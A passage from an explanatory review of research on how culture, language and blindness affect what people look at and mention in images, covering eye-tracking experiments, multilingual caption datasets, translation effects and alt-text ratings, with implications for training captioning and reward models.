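People in the second study tended to talk about what they had looked at, but the link was moderate. Across all 66 participants, looking at the background and mentioning it had a correlation of 0.61. Part of this comes from pooling the two groups. If Japanese students both look at the background more and mention it more, the two measures will correlate in the combined sample even if they are unrelated within each group. Removing the group averages, using the paper's coefficients, leaves a correlation of about 0.45. When Senzaki and colleagues analyzed each group separately, the correlations for fish and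 for background ranged from about 0.25 to 0.35, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

Senzaki and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a group difference in one measure remains when another measure is held constant. Holding wording constant reduced the cultural difference in gaze from 0.49 to 0.18 in standardised units. They concluded that people look at different things because they construct descriptions in culturally familiar ways. Holding gaze constant also reduced the difference in wording, from 0.61 to 0.40, but they took the larger drop in the gaze difference as evidence that wording affects gaze more than gaze affects wording.

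This analysis can't settle whether wording affected gaze or gaze affected wording. People described each video after it had finished, so their words couldn't have moved their eyes during it. A plan for what to say could have, but nobody measured that. The unequal drops also have a possible statistical explanation. In an analysis like this, whichever measure differs more between the groups tends to explain more of the other, and here the groups differed more in wording than in gaze. The comparison between the two studies is better causal evidence, because the instruction to describe came before the viewing.

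### From viewers to annotators

Much like the students in the second study, annotators who write captions know before they look at an image that they will have to describe it. Experiments in which people only watch could therefore underestimate how much two annotator pools will differ. If the fish results also hold for ordinary photographs, a model trained on one pool's captions would learn that pool's habits about what to mention and what to mention first.

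Choosing between two finished captions is a different task from describing a scene. The captions direct the annotator's eyes to particular parts of the image, and someone who would have started with the river may still be happy with a caption that starts with the fish. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Rating how much one likes a picture is closer to what Chua's participants did, but the evidence on where people look during that task is mixed.

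Cultural differences also seem to appear when viewers search an image rather than describe it. Masuda, Ishii and Kimura (2016), in *When Does the Culturally Dominant Mode of Attention Appear or Disappear?*, had Canadian and Japanese students search for a change between two rapidly alternating versions of a sports photograph. When there was a change, the groups behaved alike on most measures, and both found changes to the athlete faster than changes to the background. But in 6 of the 30 trials, the two versions were identical, and the students searched for a minute. In those trials, Canadians spent 56% of their recorded looking time on the athlete, compared with 47% for Japanese students. Several of the paper's effect sizes are greater than 1, which is impossible for the measure it uses, so the raw times are safer to rely on.

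Masuda and colleagues suggest that people fall back on their culture's usual way of looking when a task is long and difficult. If so, cultural differences are more likely to appear when annotators write detailed captions or search for subtle errors than when they make a quick choice.

### Grammar as a rival explanation

Japanese and American students differ in language as well as society, and Tajima and Duffield argue that Japanese grammar could explain the fish results. Japanese normally puts the main verb at the end of the sentence and descriptive phrases before the thing they describe, so speakers who mention the setting usually mention it early. Tajima and Duffield suggest that constantly building sentences this way may also get speakers into the habit of attending to the setting.

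Chinese speakers can help separate the effects of culture and grammar, because Chinese falls grammatically between Japanese and English but orders verbs and objects much more like English. They should resemble Japanese speakers if a shared East Asian culture explains the results, and be closer to English speakers if grammar does. Tajima and Duffield had 43 Japanese, 33 English and 44 Chinese speakers describe illustrations and photographs in writing, then tested their memory for details outside the centre.

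| Average per person | Japanese | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrations described with context before the main event, out of 3 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Peripheral items mentioned in the photographs | 15.1 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Peripheral items per 100 central items | 213 | 112 | 83 |
| Picture fragments correctly judged old or new, out of 40 | 31.4 | 26.8 | 22.1 |
| Questions about details answered correctly, out of 12 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

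The Chinese speakers fell between the other two groups in their tendency to put context first. But they mentioned the fewest peripheral items, which is a serious problem for the idea of a single East Asian way of attending to pictures.

The case for grammar is weaker. The Chinese participants were students living in Japan, some of whom may have still been preparing for university, and they wrote much less than the others. Their memory scores were also suspiciously low, averaging 22 out of 40 on the fragments, when guessing would average 20. The sample questions about details offered two answers each, so if the rest did too, both the Chinese and English speakers scored close to chance on those questions. The Japanese students may simply have looked more carefully. Three languages are also too few to separate the effect of grammar from other differences between the groups.

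Other results are hard to explain by grammar alone. Chua's Chinese students looked more at backgrounds during a task that required them to say only a number. Senzaki and colleagues note that they gave a point for any mention of the fish or the background in the first sentence, so word order within that sentence couldn't have affected the score. They accept that they didn't fully rule out an effect of language, and cite experiments with bilinguals that found effects of both language and culture.

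Whatever the cause, the Chinese speakers said less about the setting than the Japanese speakers did. A developer who recruits in China to balance a mostly American pool therefore can't assume that the new captions will resemble Japanese ones.

### Larger studies find no clear divide

Most of the studies so far tested a few dozen students. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three prominent experiments with a much larger sample and published their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. They compared American students with Asian international students in the United States on three tasks:

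- **Global and local perception**, which tests whether people tend to see a large pattern or the small parts that make it up.
- **Length judgments**, in which people judge a line either by its actual length or in proportion to something else, such as a surrounding frame.
- **Change detection**, in which people look for differences between versions of a scene.

They found relatively little evidence of robust, consistent differences on any of them. Chinese and American students differed somewhat in detecting changes, but the differences weren't consistent across measures. All the Asian students lived in the United States, and they might have differed more from Americans if tested in their home countries. However, Chua's Chinese participants also lived in the United States, and a difference still appeared.

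Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, also followed a plan fixed in advance. They tested 993 people in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. In simple, timed tasks, participants had to find one shape or character within a pattern, or recognise a large pattern made of many small parts. According to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), the results showed no clear divide between East and West, and the Filipino sample closely resembled the Slovak one.

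This counts against the broad theory, which treats analytic and holistic thinking as general styles that should appear in basic tasks. It is weaker evidence against the fish study, because the 11 countries include neither Japan nor any country in North America, and Taiwan is the only one that clearly belongs to East Asia as Nisbett and Masuda define it.

The tasks may also measure different things. A typical test of global and local perception uses small letters arranged to form a large one, such as an H made of many S's. Someone who notices the H first has seen the whole before the parts, but the figure has no background, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same person would mention the seaweed behind a fish. Describing a scene also involves deciding what another person would want to know, which a reaction-time test doesn't measure.

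Some direct evidence suggests that holistic attention is more than one ability. *Dimensions of holistic thinking* (2021) distinguished several kinds of holistic thinking and prompted participants to use one or another. Each prompt affected only the tasks that called for that kind of thinking. The prompts also eliminated the differences between cultural groups. Those differences were generally unrelated to how independent or socially connected people said they were, which is a problem for Nisbett's social explanation.

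If a brief prompt can remove a group difference, annotation guidelines may too. A guideline that specifies how much of the setting to describe would probably bring captions from two pools of annotators closer together. It would also impose the developer's choice of what matters in an image on both pools.

### Cluttered streets and sparse ones

Another explanation is that people learn how to look from the places they live in. Like the carpentered-world explanation of illusions, it attributes the difference to the physical environment, but researchers can test this one by changing what people see. Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda found that photographs of Japanese streets were more complex than those of American streets, with more overlapping objects and less distinct edges. People who had just looked at the Japanese streets noticed more changes in the backgrounds of other pictures than people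 who had looked at the American streets, whichever country they came from.

Ueda and Komiya used the same street photographs to study eye movements. They randomly assigned 32 Kyoto University students to view Japanese or American streets, and measured their gaze on neutral pictures, such as a dog in a park, before and after. Students viewing Japanese streets spread their gaze more widely than those viewing American ones. The effect seemed to carry over to new neutral pictures with a single object. The average distance of gaze points from their centre rose from 120 to 148 pixels among students who had seen Japanese streets, but barely changed among those who had seen American streets, from 132 to 129.

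The other results were less convincing. For neutral pictures with several objects, gaze spread out in both groups. For pictures students had already seen once, the Japanese-street group's average number of looks at the central object fell from 3.4 to 2.9, while the American-street group's stayed at about 3.0. The two groups ended up almost equal, so most of the contrast comes from a difference that existed before either group saw the streets. With only 16 people in each group, that initial difference could easily be due to chance.

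The experiment also measured a very short-term effect. In the second half, students saw three more street photographs before each neutral one, so the "after" measurements came seconds after a reminder. Years of living in a busy city could have a similar effect, but this experiment can't show it. Ueda and Komiya studied only Japanese participants, and they didn't test whether clutter was responsible, which would require comparing busy and sparse streets within one country.

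Ueda and Komiya think visual experience might explain the conflicting results with Chinese students in the United States, who may have differed in how long they had lived there and how recently they had been in China. If gaze really adapts within minutes, the images an annotator has just worked on could matter too. An annotator who has spent an hour captioning crowded markets might look at the next portrait differently from one who has been captioning product photos, even if both grew up in the same town.

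## Captions by native speakers of many languages

The fish-scene experiments compared two or three groups at a time, using a few dozen people and a handful of videos. Collections of native captions, which people write in their own language rather than translate from someone else's caption, allow a much broader comparison. When people in many countries caption the same photographs, researchers can count what each group mentions.

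*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection that most of this research uses, which contains 3,600 photographs and 261,375 captions in 36 languages. Developers still test new systems on it. According to *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), the makers of one multilingual search system chose it over larger collections because its captions aren't translations.

### How Google collected the captions

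Google picked 100 photographs for each language from Open Images, a large public collection, using the GPS coordinates stored in the files. Each set was supposed to come from an area where people speak the language. If there weren't enough photographs, Google widened the search to a country where people speak it, then to the continent, then to the whole world. This worked for most languages, but 14 of the photographs for Persian came from elsewhere on the continent, and all 100 for Hindi came from the worldwide pool because Bengali and Telugu had already used up those from the region. Thapliyal and colleagues also warn that tourists may have taken some of the pictures.

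Annotators then captioned every photograph in all 36 languages, usually with two people per language working independently. They were paid professionals who could read English and, where possible, were native speakers of the language they captioned in. For each batch of 15 photographs, they first rated English captions generated by a model. Then they saw the photographs one at a time, without the English captions, and wrote their own. Google chose batches of 15 so that annotators would forget the English wording but keep its style. In a blog post about the dataset, Thapliyal and Pont-Tuset (2022) say captions in this style describe the main objects doing activities in an environment.

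The written instructions asked annotators to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend. Annotators were asked to cover the whole image and name things as specifically as practical, so "young boy" was better than "person". The instructions suggested starting with the most noticeable object or person, then identifying the relation between the main objects, the main activity, the attributes and the background, and finally putting everything together.

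These rules make the captions easier to compare, but they probably remove some of the differences psychologists were looking for. The Japanese students in the fish study tended to begin with the setting, whereas Google's annotators had just read 15 English captions that put the main object first, and were instructed to describe the background last. Crossmodal-3600 is therefore a poor test of what speakers of different languages would mention first, though it is still a fairly conservative test of whether they mention different things.

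### Counting what people mention

Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, used these captions to measure which things people mention in 31 languages. Their method had four steps:

1. They translated every caption into English with Google's translation service. They left out Bengali, Maori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu, because native speakers rate the service poorly for those languages.
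2. They selected 649 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings in a hierarchy. "Squirrel", for example, comes under "rodent", "mammal" and "animal". At the top of their list were 25 broad categories of visible things, such as people, clothing and sky.
3. Software picked out the nouns in each translated caption and matched them to categories. When a noun had several meanings, a language model chose the one that best fitted the sentence.
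4. They recorded by hand which of the 25 broad categories each photograph contained, and discarded mentions of anything absent. A caption about a woman with her back to the camera mentions a camera, but the picture doesn't show one.

Berger and Ponti checked the method by hand on 155 captions. Those captions mentioned 247 things, and the software correctly found 240 of them. It also made seven wrong matches.

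They then scored each category by the share of captions that mentioned it, or anything below it in the hierarchy. One photograph shows two Balinese dancers in costume. Both Indonesian captions mentioned dancers, so the score for dancers in Indonesian was 1. Only one of the three Dutch captions did, so the Dutch score was one third. Another Dutch writer called them people, and the third mentioned only the costume and the performance.

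Languages from nearby places tended to have more similar scores. Differences in scores had a correlation of 0.34 with geographic distance and 0.26 with distance between language families. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak, since 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Berger and Ponti found no link with a third measure, which is often used to estimate how similar two languages are in structure. But the version they used compares only speech sounds, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of grammar.

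Speakers of every language mentioned living things often. When a photograph contained an animal, an average of 69% of captions mentioned it. The average was 66% for people and 67% for food. Captions mentioned bags (11%), clocks and watches (9%) and jewellery (7%) least often. The languages differed most in how often captions mentioned the sky, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, followed by plants (7 points) and mountains (6 points).

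Speakers of different languages therefore disagree most about whether the landscape is worth mentioning, as the fish study would suggest, but they don't necessarily divide into East and West. In *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, Buettner and Kovashka (2024) counted words in the same collection. Captions in East Asian languages mentioned mountains an average of 218 times per language, compared with 171 for European languages. The averages were closer for trees (275 and 271) and buildings (253 and 245). The Swahili captions mentioned buildings 502 times, about twice as often as either group, though Swahili is one of the languages Berger and Ponti excluded because of poor translation.

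### English and Japanese captions

Crossmodal-3600 has only about two captions per photograph in each language, so a difference between two particular languages could come from the habits of a few writers. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese using much larger collections. MSCOCO contains about 120,000 photographs with around five English captions each. STAIR Captions has five Japanese captions for each of the same photographs, written by about 2,100 people. The table gives the five broad categories with the largest differences in each direction.

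| More often in English | Ratio | More often in Japanese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments (not significant) | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

In one collection of captions, Japanese writers mentioned clothing about twice as often as English writers. In Crossmodal-3600, the ratio was 3.78. When Berger and Ponti compared individual garments, only shirts showed a significant difference in both collections. Much of the apparent general interest in clothes could therefore come from a Japanese habit of identifying people by their shirts.

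The list fits the theory of holistic attention poorly. Clothes and body parts usually belong to the people in a picture rather than to its background. English writers also mentioned buildings, furniture and water more often than Japanese writers, even though Japanese students had emphasised water in the fish scenes. Only mountains clearly fit the prediction.

Different instructions could instead explain the clothing result. MSCOCO's English writers had instructions to leave out unimportant details, so they may have left out clothing for that reason. The writers for STAIR Captions had no such rule. But the writers for Crossmodal-3600 all had the same instructions, and the clothing gap there was larger. Crossmodal-3600 had only a small number of writers, but the other two collections don't have that weakness. A real difference between English and Japanese speakers seems more likely than two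 unrelated problems producing the same result.

Captions also differ between Western languages, so the difference isn't simply one between East and West. Buettner and Kovashka compared English and German captions of another set of photographs. English speakers mentioned shirts 112% more often than German speakers did, and trousers 143% more often, while German speakers mentioned tables 37% more often.

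### Photographs from busy places

Berger and Ponti also tested part of the proposal that busier Japanese surroundings shape how people look at things. They counted the things people mentioned in their captions for photographs from Japanese-speaking and English-speaking areas. Speakers of all 31 languages mentioned more things when captioning the Japanese photographs.

The result of 31 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it seems because all 31 groups described the same pictures. If the 100 photographs chosen for Japanese happen to be more crowded, every language will show the difference. Photographs in a set can also be very alike. Berger and Ponti noticed that 17 of the 100 Ukrainian photographs show a single large protest. Their result is decent evidence that these photographs of Japanese places contain more to mention, but it doesn't test whether living in such places changes how people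 look at other pictures.

They also compared how people described photographs from their own region and from elsewhere. Speakers of most languages mentioned about the same number of things in both. Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai speakers mentioned noticeably more in photographs from their own region. They may have recognised more in those photographs, the photographs may have contained more, or both. Comparing how outsiders described the same photographs would help to separate these explanations.

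### Do several languages cover more than one?

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a picture a group of captions covers in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*. They had GPT-4 translate Crossmodal-3600 captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean into English. Software then turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects mentioned, their attributes and the relations between them. "A black cat on a blue chair" gives two objects (cat and chair), two attributes (black and blue) and one relation (on).

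For each photograph, the researchers combined the graphs from several captions, counting repeated items only once. They compared sets in one language with sets that took one caption from each of three languages. If people differ only as individuals, mixing languages shouldn't increase coverage. On average, the single-language sets contained 2.98 objects and the mixed sets 4.35, an increase of 46%. Relations increased by 66% and attributes by 67%. The mixed sets also had a 53% wider range of emotional tone, which the researchers measured with word lists.

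These figures may be much too high. Crossmodal-3600 contains two English captions for each photograph, and usually two in most other languages. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they made single-language sets that match the sets of three. If they compared two captions with three, the extra caption alone could increase the number of objects by up to 50%, even if every writer had the same habits.

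They also ran comparisons that avoid this problem. They had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, write three captions per photograph in each of five languages, and collected captions from a commercial Google service. Averaged over the two systems, sets that mixed languages contained about 22% more objects than single-language sets. This is good evidence that the language of a request affects what a model describes, but weaker evidence about people.

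The most direct human comparison was small, with ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan captioning 30 photographs. Combining English and Japanese captions gave 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than combining English captions alone. Part of this gain could be due to the Japanese participants' more detailed captions, which would also make a Japanese-only set larger than an English-only one.

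One of these photographs shows a lobby with luggage and tables. The three English captions that Ye and colleagues print focus on the luggage. One describes it as unattended, another as lined up beside tables with jackets on them, and the third as sitting next to tables. All three Japanese captions begin with a man sitting or waiting among the bags. Someone reading only the English captions could reasonably conclude that nobody was there. The researchers chose this example because they thought it represented broader trends, but here the English captions omit a person rather than part of the background.

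Ye and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations:

- **Translation errors.** Fifteen native speakers gave the translations an average of 4.68 out of 5 and judged that they preserved about 98% of the important visual information. However, the captions they checked came from AI models, and human captions may be harder to translate.
- **Traces of the original language.** A simple classifier tried to identify each translated caption's original language and was right 16.4% of the time, when guessing would give 14.3%. Translation had apparently left few traces. But the classifier could have used a caption's content as well, so the differences in content must also be slight or hard to detect in a single caption.
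- **The use of English.** When the researchers measured how spread out the captions were without translating them, mixed-language sets still varied more.
- **Objects that aren't there.** They repeated the test on photographs with detailed lists of their contents and counted only listed objects. A mixture of English, French and Chinese captions from the Google service covered 23.9% more of these objects than three English captions did.

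They also trained a captioning model separately on 1,800 human captions from each language. For six of the seven languages, the model trained on that language's captions best matched new captions from the same language. For Chinese, the model trained on French captions did slightly better. A captioning model can therefore pick up the habits of a pool of annotators from fairly little data. These may be habits of individual writers as much as of a language, since the training and test captions came from the same pool.

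### What translation loses

Developers who want a captioning or search model in another language often translate English captions, which are plentiful. Even a perfect translation describes only what the English writer chose to mention. Buettner and Kovashka measured how much this hurts performance on a search task, in which a model had to find the photograph that matched a German caption, or the caption that matched a photograph. They trained the same model on different kinds of captions and always tested it on native German ones. They scored it by mean recall, the average of the percentages of searches in which the right answer came first, in the top five and in the top ten.

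| Captions used for training | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| English | 26.9 |
| German, machine-translated from English | 33.4 |
| German, professionally translated from English | 36.8 |
| Native German | 38.4 |

Native captions scored 5.0 points higher than machine translations. Professional translation removed 3.4 points of that gap, so most of the gap came from translation quality. Buettner and Kovashka think the other 1.6 points reflect differences in how English and German speakers perceive pictures. The translators worked from the text alone and couldn't add anything the English writer had left out. They also couldn't know that an object described as a table was what a German writer called a "Heurigen bench", named after Austrian wine taverns. But the native captions used for training and testing came from the same group of 185 people, so the model could have learned that group's phrasing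 as well as what its members noticed.

In a follow-up, *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) tried to close the gap by rewriting English captions before translating them. They gave a vision-language model a photograph, its English caption and an example of how English and Japanese (or German) speakers had captioned a similar photograph. The model then adjusted the English caption to reflect similar differences. In one case, the Japanese speaker had mentioned a snowboarder's blue clothing, so the model added a skier's red hat to the caption.

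Adding these rewritten captions to the training data raised mean recall for Japanese from 38.5 to 41.2, compared with 44.7 for native Japanese captions. For German, mean recall rose from 37.4 to 38.8, the same as for native German captions.

These German scores also suggest that the earlier experiment overstated how much worse machine translations are than native captions. The gap was 1.4 points this time, down from 5.0, after the researchers changed how they trained the model and allowed longer translations, which they say greatly improved the quality. The gap for Japanese was still 6.2 points, but translation into Japanese may also be less accurate.

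Buettner and colleagues then collected the searches that a model trained on native captions got right and one trained on translations got wrong. They argue that these cases isolate differences in perception. Their rewriting method scored 13.9 on the German cases and 15.1 on the Japanese ones, which was 4.7 and 3.7 points better than paraphrasing the English captions. The model trained on native captions scored 55.0 and 58.9, so the rewriting method scored only about a quarter as high. The cases also don't isolate perception as well as the researchers suggest, because a translation error or luck could make one model succeed where the other failed.

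Rewriting captions in a Japanese manner helped little with Chinese. A model trained on these captions scored 54.4 on Chinese captions, compared with 54.5 for a model trained on ordinary paraphrases. This fits Tajima and Duffield's finding that Chinese and Japanese speakers described pictures differently.

Translated captions can still work well for some purposes, such as ranking captioning models. Thapliyal and colleagues found that rankings based on machine translations of the English captions matched human judgments about as well as rankings based on native captions. The researchers think this is because their human judges cared more about how informative a caption was than how fluent it was.

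### Grammar, knowledge and individual writers

Differences between languages can affect captions regardless of what the writer notices in an image. Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, measured several grammatical features in captions by native speakers. They found the passive voice in 7.6% of English captions, 1.2% of German captions and 0.2% of Chinese captions. The passive lets a writer leave out who performs an action, so a preference for it could affect how often captions mention people.

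Differences in the use of numbers are harder to attribute to grammar. Chinese writers used a number above one in 34% of captions, and English and Japanese writers did so in 13%. Chinese nouns usually have no plural form, so a number is one way to make clear that there are several of something, but the same is true of Japanese. Most of the Chinese captions described different photographs from the Japanese ones, which may explain the difference better than grammar or culture.

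People also vary in what they can recognise. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) compared English, German and Dutch captions and found pictures that speakers of one language described easily but speakers of another couldn't identify. Writers in all three languages mentioned ethnicity disproportionately often when describing people who weren't white, so adding annotators from neighbouring countries wouldn't have corrected that bias.

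Differences in knowledge may also explain why some captions are more specific than others. *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) reports that Hindi speakers often wrote only "game" where English speakers named the sport, or described another part of the picture instead. The Hindi speakers may have known the sport less well, or "game" may be the normal word in Hindi for such a scene, and the captions don't show which.

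The small number of writers is a more serious problem for Crossmodal-3600. Berger and Ponti say it used only two annotators per language. Thapliyal and colleagues say two people captioned each photograph and three ratings went into each quality score, so each language may have had somewhat more than two annotators. Either way, a few people's habits could be mistaken for those of all the language's speakers.

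Captions of one photograph, of cars in the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart, show how much two speakers of the same language can differ. One German caption describes racing cars of various colours with numbers on them, while the other identifies the museum and names the front car as a silver Porsche 718 convertible. One Romanian writer thought the picture showed toy cars on a white shelf, and another saw an old grey Porsche in a white room. Thapliyal and colleagues point out that a Spanish caption mentions the number 42 and a Thai one mentions convertibles, details missing from the English captions. This is good evidence that the annotators weren't translating, but not that Spanish speakers care about numbers, since the other Spanish caption doesn't mention one.

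The patterns Berger and Ponti found across all 31 languages are more reliable than any claim about one language, because individual habits should partly cancel out. The difference between English and Japanese mentions of clothing is the best supported of the two-language comparisons, since it appears both in a large pool and under identical instructions. Even there, language and culture vary together. Comparing captions by people who share a language but live in different countries, such as Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico, would help to separate their effects.

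### Writing a caption and choosing one

These captions are useful evidence of what people mention unprompted, since nobody asked the writers whether a shirt or the sky was important. The captions don't show which description the same people would rather receive. Writers who know a place well may also leave out what a foreign reader needs.

In *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018) tested whether people prefer descriptions originally written in their own language to translated ones, and found that on the whole readers didn't distinguish between the two. Native captions can therefore help a model find the right photograph without appealing more to readers. A developer who built preference pairs with every native caption chosen and every translation rejected would train the reward model on a preference that readers may not have.

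## Image descriptions rated by blind and sighted people

Annotators who share a country and a language can still want different things from an image description. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns a web page into speech or braille. For each image, it reads out the alt text, a description stored in the page's code. Blind people rely on these descriptions, but most of the people who write and rate them are sighted.

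*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that fewer than 6% of images on English-language Wikipedia and 0.1% on English-language Twitter have descriptions. Vision-language models could supply the missing descriptions, provided developers train them on judgments that match what blind readers need.

### Wikipedia pictures rated by both groups

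Kreiss and colleagues had blind and sighted people rate the same descriptions. The researchers placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles. For example, a photograph of a church appeared in the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers then described each image for people who couldn't see it, without guidance on what to include. Their descriptions averaged about 25 words.

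Next, 59 sighted crowd workers and 16 blind or low-vision people read the articles and rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. One of the 16 had low vision, and the others were totally blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light. Sighted participants rated each description twice, first without the image and then with it. The comparison between the groups covers 68 descriptions, each rated by four people in the blind group. An earlier version of the paper by Kreiss and colleagues gives the correlations between their average ratings.

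| Quality | What people judged | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | How good the description was | about 0.5 |
| Imaginability | Whether it helped them picture the image | about 0.5 |
| Relevance | Whether it covered the relevant information | above 0.6 |
| Irrelevance | Whether it avoided unnecessary information | about 0.5 |
| Fit | Whether the image suited the article | 0.82 before sighted people saw the image, 0.67 after |

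A correlation of 0.5 is a weak basis for using one group's ratings in place of the other's. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the groups would prefer the same description in about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs, compared with half by chance.

But part of the disagreement is noise, because four people is a small sample. If any two blind raters' scores correlated at 0.3, for instance, the averages from two separate groups of four blind raters would correlate at only 0.63. The paper doesn't report how well the blind raters agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to sight.

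Blind and sighted participants agreed that the surrounding article matters. Among blind participants, relevance (coefficient 0.44) predicted the overall rating about as strongly as imaginability (0.42). Sighted participants' ratings showed the same pattern.

Seeing the image made little difference to sighted participants' ratings, except their ratings of fit. The other changes were so small that published accounts differ on their direction. Figures in the earlier version show slightly lower correlations with blind participants' ratings when the image was visible, while *ContextRef* (2023) describes the correlations as slightly higher.

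### How much detail to give

Blind and sighted participants disagreed most clearly about length. Blind participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Sighted participants' overall ratings had no significant relationship with length. Both groups thought longer descriptions contained more irrelevant information, but the correlation was stronger for sighted participants (−0.47, compared with −0.28 for blind participants). Kreiss and colleagues point out that popular alt text guidelines often recommend keeping it short, which may reflect sighted people's intuitions.

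The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to sight. Most of the sighted crowd workers spent 20 to 30 minutes on the task and earned $6.15. Most of the blind participants, whom the researchers recruited through email lists, spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours and earned $75. The blind participants took longer partly because they had extra questions to answer. Even so, crowd workers in a hurry have a reason to dislike long text that well-paid participants don't have.

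*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) reports a survey in which eight blind or low-vision people compared short and long answers to questions about images. They ranked the long answer first 75% of the time and rated its helpfulness 2.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.93 for the short one. But expert describers wrote the long answers and crowd workers wrote the short ones, so the result could be due to the experts' skill, the answers' length, or both.

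For *Sightation Counts*, a study of school science diagrams, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision teachers, three of whom independently stressed that descriptions shouldn't be too long. The descriptions in that dataset averaged 188 words, over seven times as many as the Wikipedia ones. Perhaps many blind readers want more than 25 words but fewer than 188. If so, they prefer longer descriptions only up to a point.

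What people want from a description also depends on the type of content. Kang and colleagues report that *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) found that blind and sighted readers differed significantly on which information in a chart's description was most useful. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) had seven blind or low-vision viewers compare professional audio descriptions of videos with AI-written ones. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons, mainly because it was concise and flowed well. They tended to choose the AI version for travel, nature and instructional videos, where they wanted a thorough list of what was on screen.

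### One photograph on two pages

Kreiss and colleagues give the example of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo's shape and roof works well in an article about gazebos but is useless in one about sculpture.

The purpose of a whole website can matter in the same way. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) studied what blind and low-vision people want to know about images on news, shopping, social media and travel sites, and in personal photo libraries. According to Kreiss and colleagues' summary, people wanted some details everywhere, including who was pictured, their facial expression and the type of place, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in some settings. Clothing mattered a great deal on shopping sites, and identity was central on news sites.

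Suppose a photograph shows a singer arriving at an awards ceremony in a long green coat. A newspaper uses it in a story about the ceremony, and a shop uses it to sell the coat.

| Page | What the reader needs | A suitable description |
|---|---|---|
| News story | Who is there, what she is doing and how she seems | Singer Mara Lind smiles and waves to photographers as she arrives at the awards ceremony. |
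| Shop | Colour, length, cut and fastenings | A dark green coat that reaches mid-calf, with wide lapels, a tie belt and two large front pockets. |

Both descriptions are accurate. Suppose 90% of blind readers prefer the first on the news page and 90% prefer the second on the shop page. If a developer combines equal numbers of votes from the two pages without recording which page each vote came from, each description wins half the time. The score gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is then zero, as if readers had no preference. When the page is included, the gap is 2.2 on each page, favouring the first description on the news page and the second on the shop page.

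In the market photo example, the two groups wanted different things from the same request. Here the same person could have both preferences, depending on the page, and a reward model that takes the page's text as input can learn both without knowing anything about the user. Context is therefore an easier problem than culture, but only if developers show annotators the page.

Writers of image descriptions disagree over whether to mention a pictured person's race, gender or disability. Sighted readers notice apparent signs of all three, so a description that omits them gives blind readers less information. But the writer is usually guessing from appearance, and may misgender someone or assign them the wrong ethnicity. It is also a problem to mention these traits only for some people, as the captions compared by van Miltenburg and colleagues did with ethnicity.

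One compromise is to use the person's own description of themselves when it is known, and otherwise to describe visible features such as skin tone, hair or a wheelchair. Ratings from blind or sighted people are poor evidence of whether a description gets the person's identity right, because blind raters can't compare it with the picture and sighted raters can see only the person's appearance. The person in the photograph, who has the most to lose from a wrong guess, usually isn't one of the raters.

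### Automatic scores and blind readers

Developers often use automatic scores to choose between descriptions. One of the best known, CLIPScore, compares a description with its image, without using the page where the image appears. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, to turn the image and the description into two lists of numbers. CLIPScore then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, counting negative values as zero.

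Kreiss and colleagues found that CLIPScore was a good measure of whether a description belonged to an image. It averaged 0.73 for the real pairs and 0.43 after the researchers shuffled the descriptions. But its correlation with blind participants' overall ratings was only 0.075.

They then added the article to the formula. The closer a description is to the article, and to what the image adds to it, the higher its new score. This raised the correlation with blind participants' ratings to 0.201, and raised the correlation with the ratings of sighted participants who had seen the image from 0.139 to 0.331. With 68 descriptions, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the result for blind participants is still compatible with no relationship.

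Another score, SPURTS, measures a text's style without using the image. Its correlation with blind participants' overall ratings was 0.41, far higher than CLIPScore's, but mostly because SPURTS, like the participants, gives longer texts higher scores. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in the ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this to only 16.6%. A reward model trained only on blind people's choices could also learn to favor length and reward a long description that is false.

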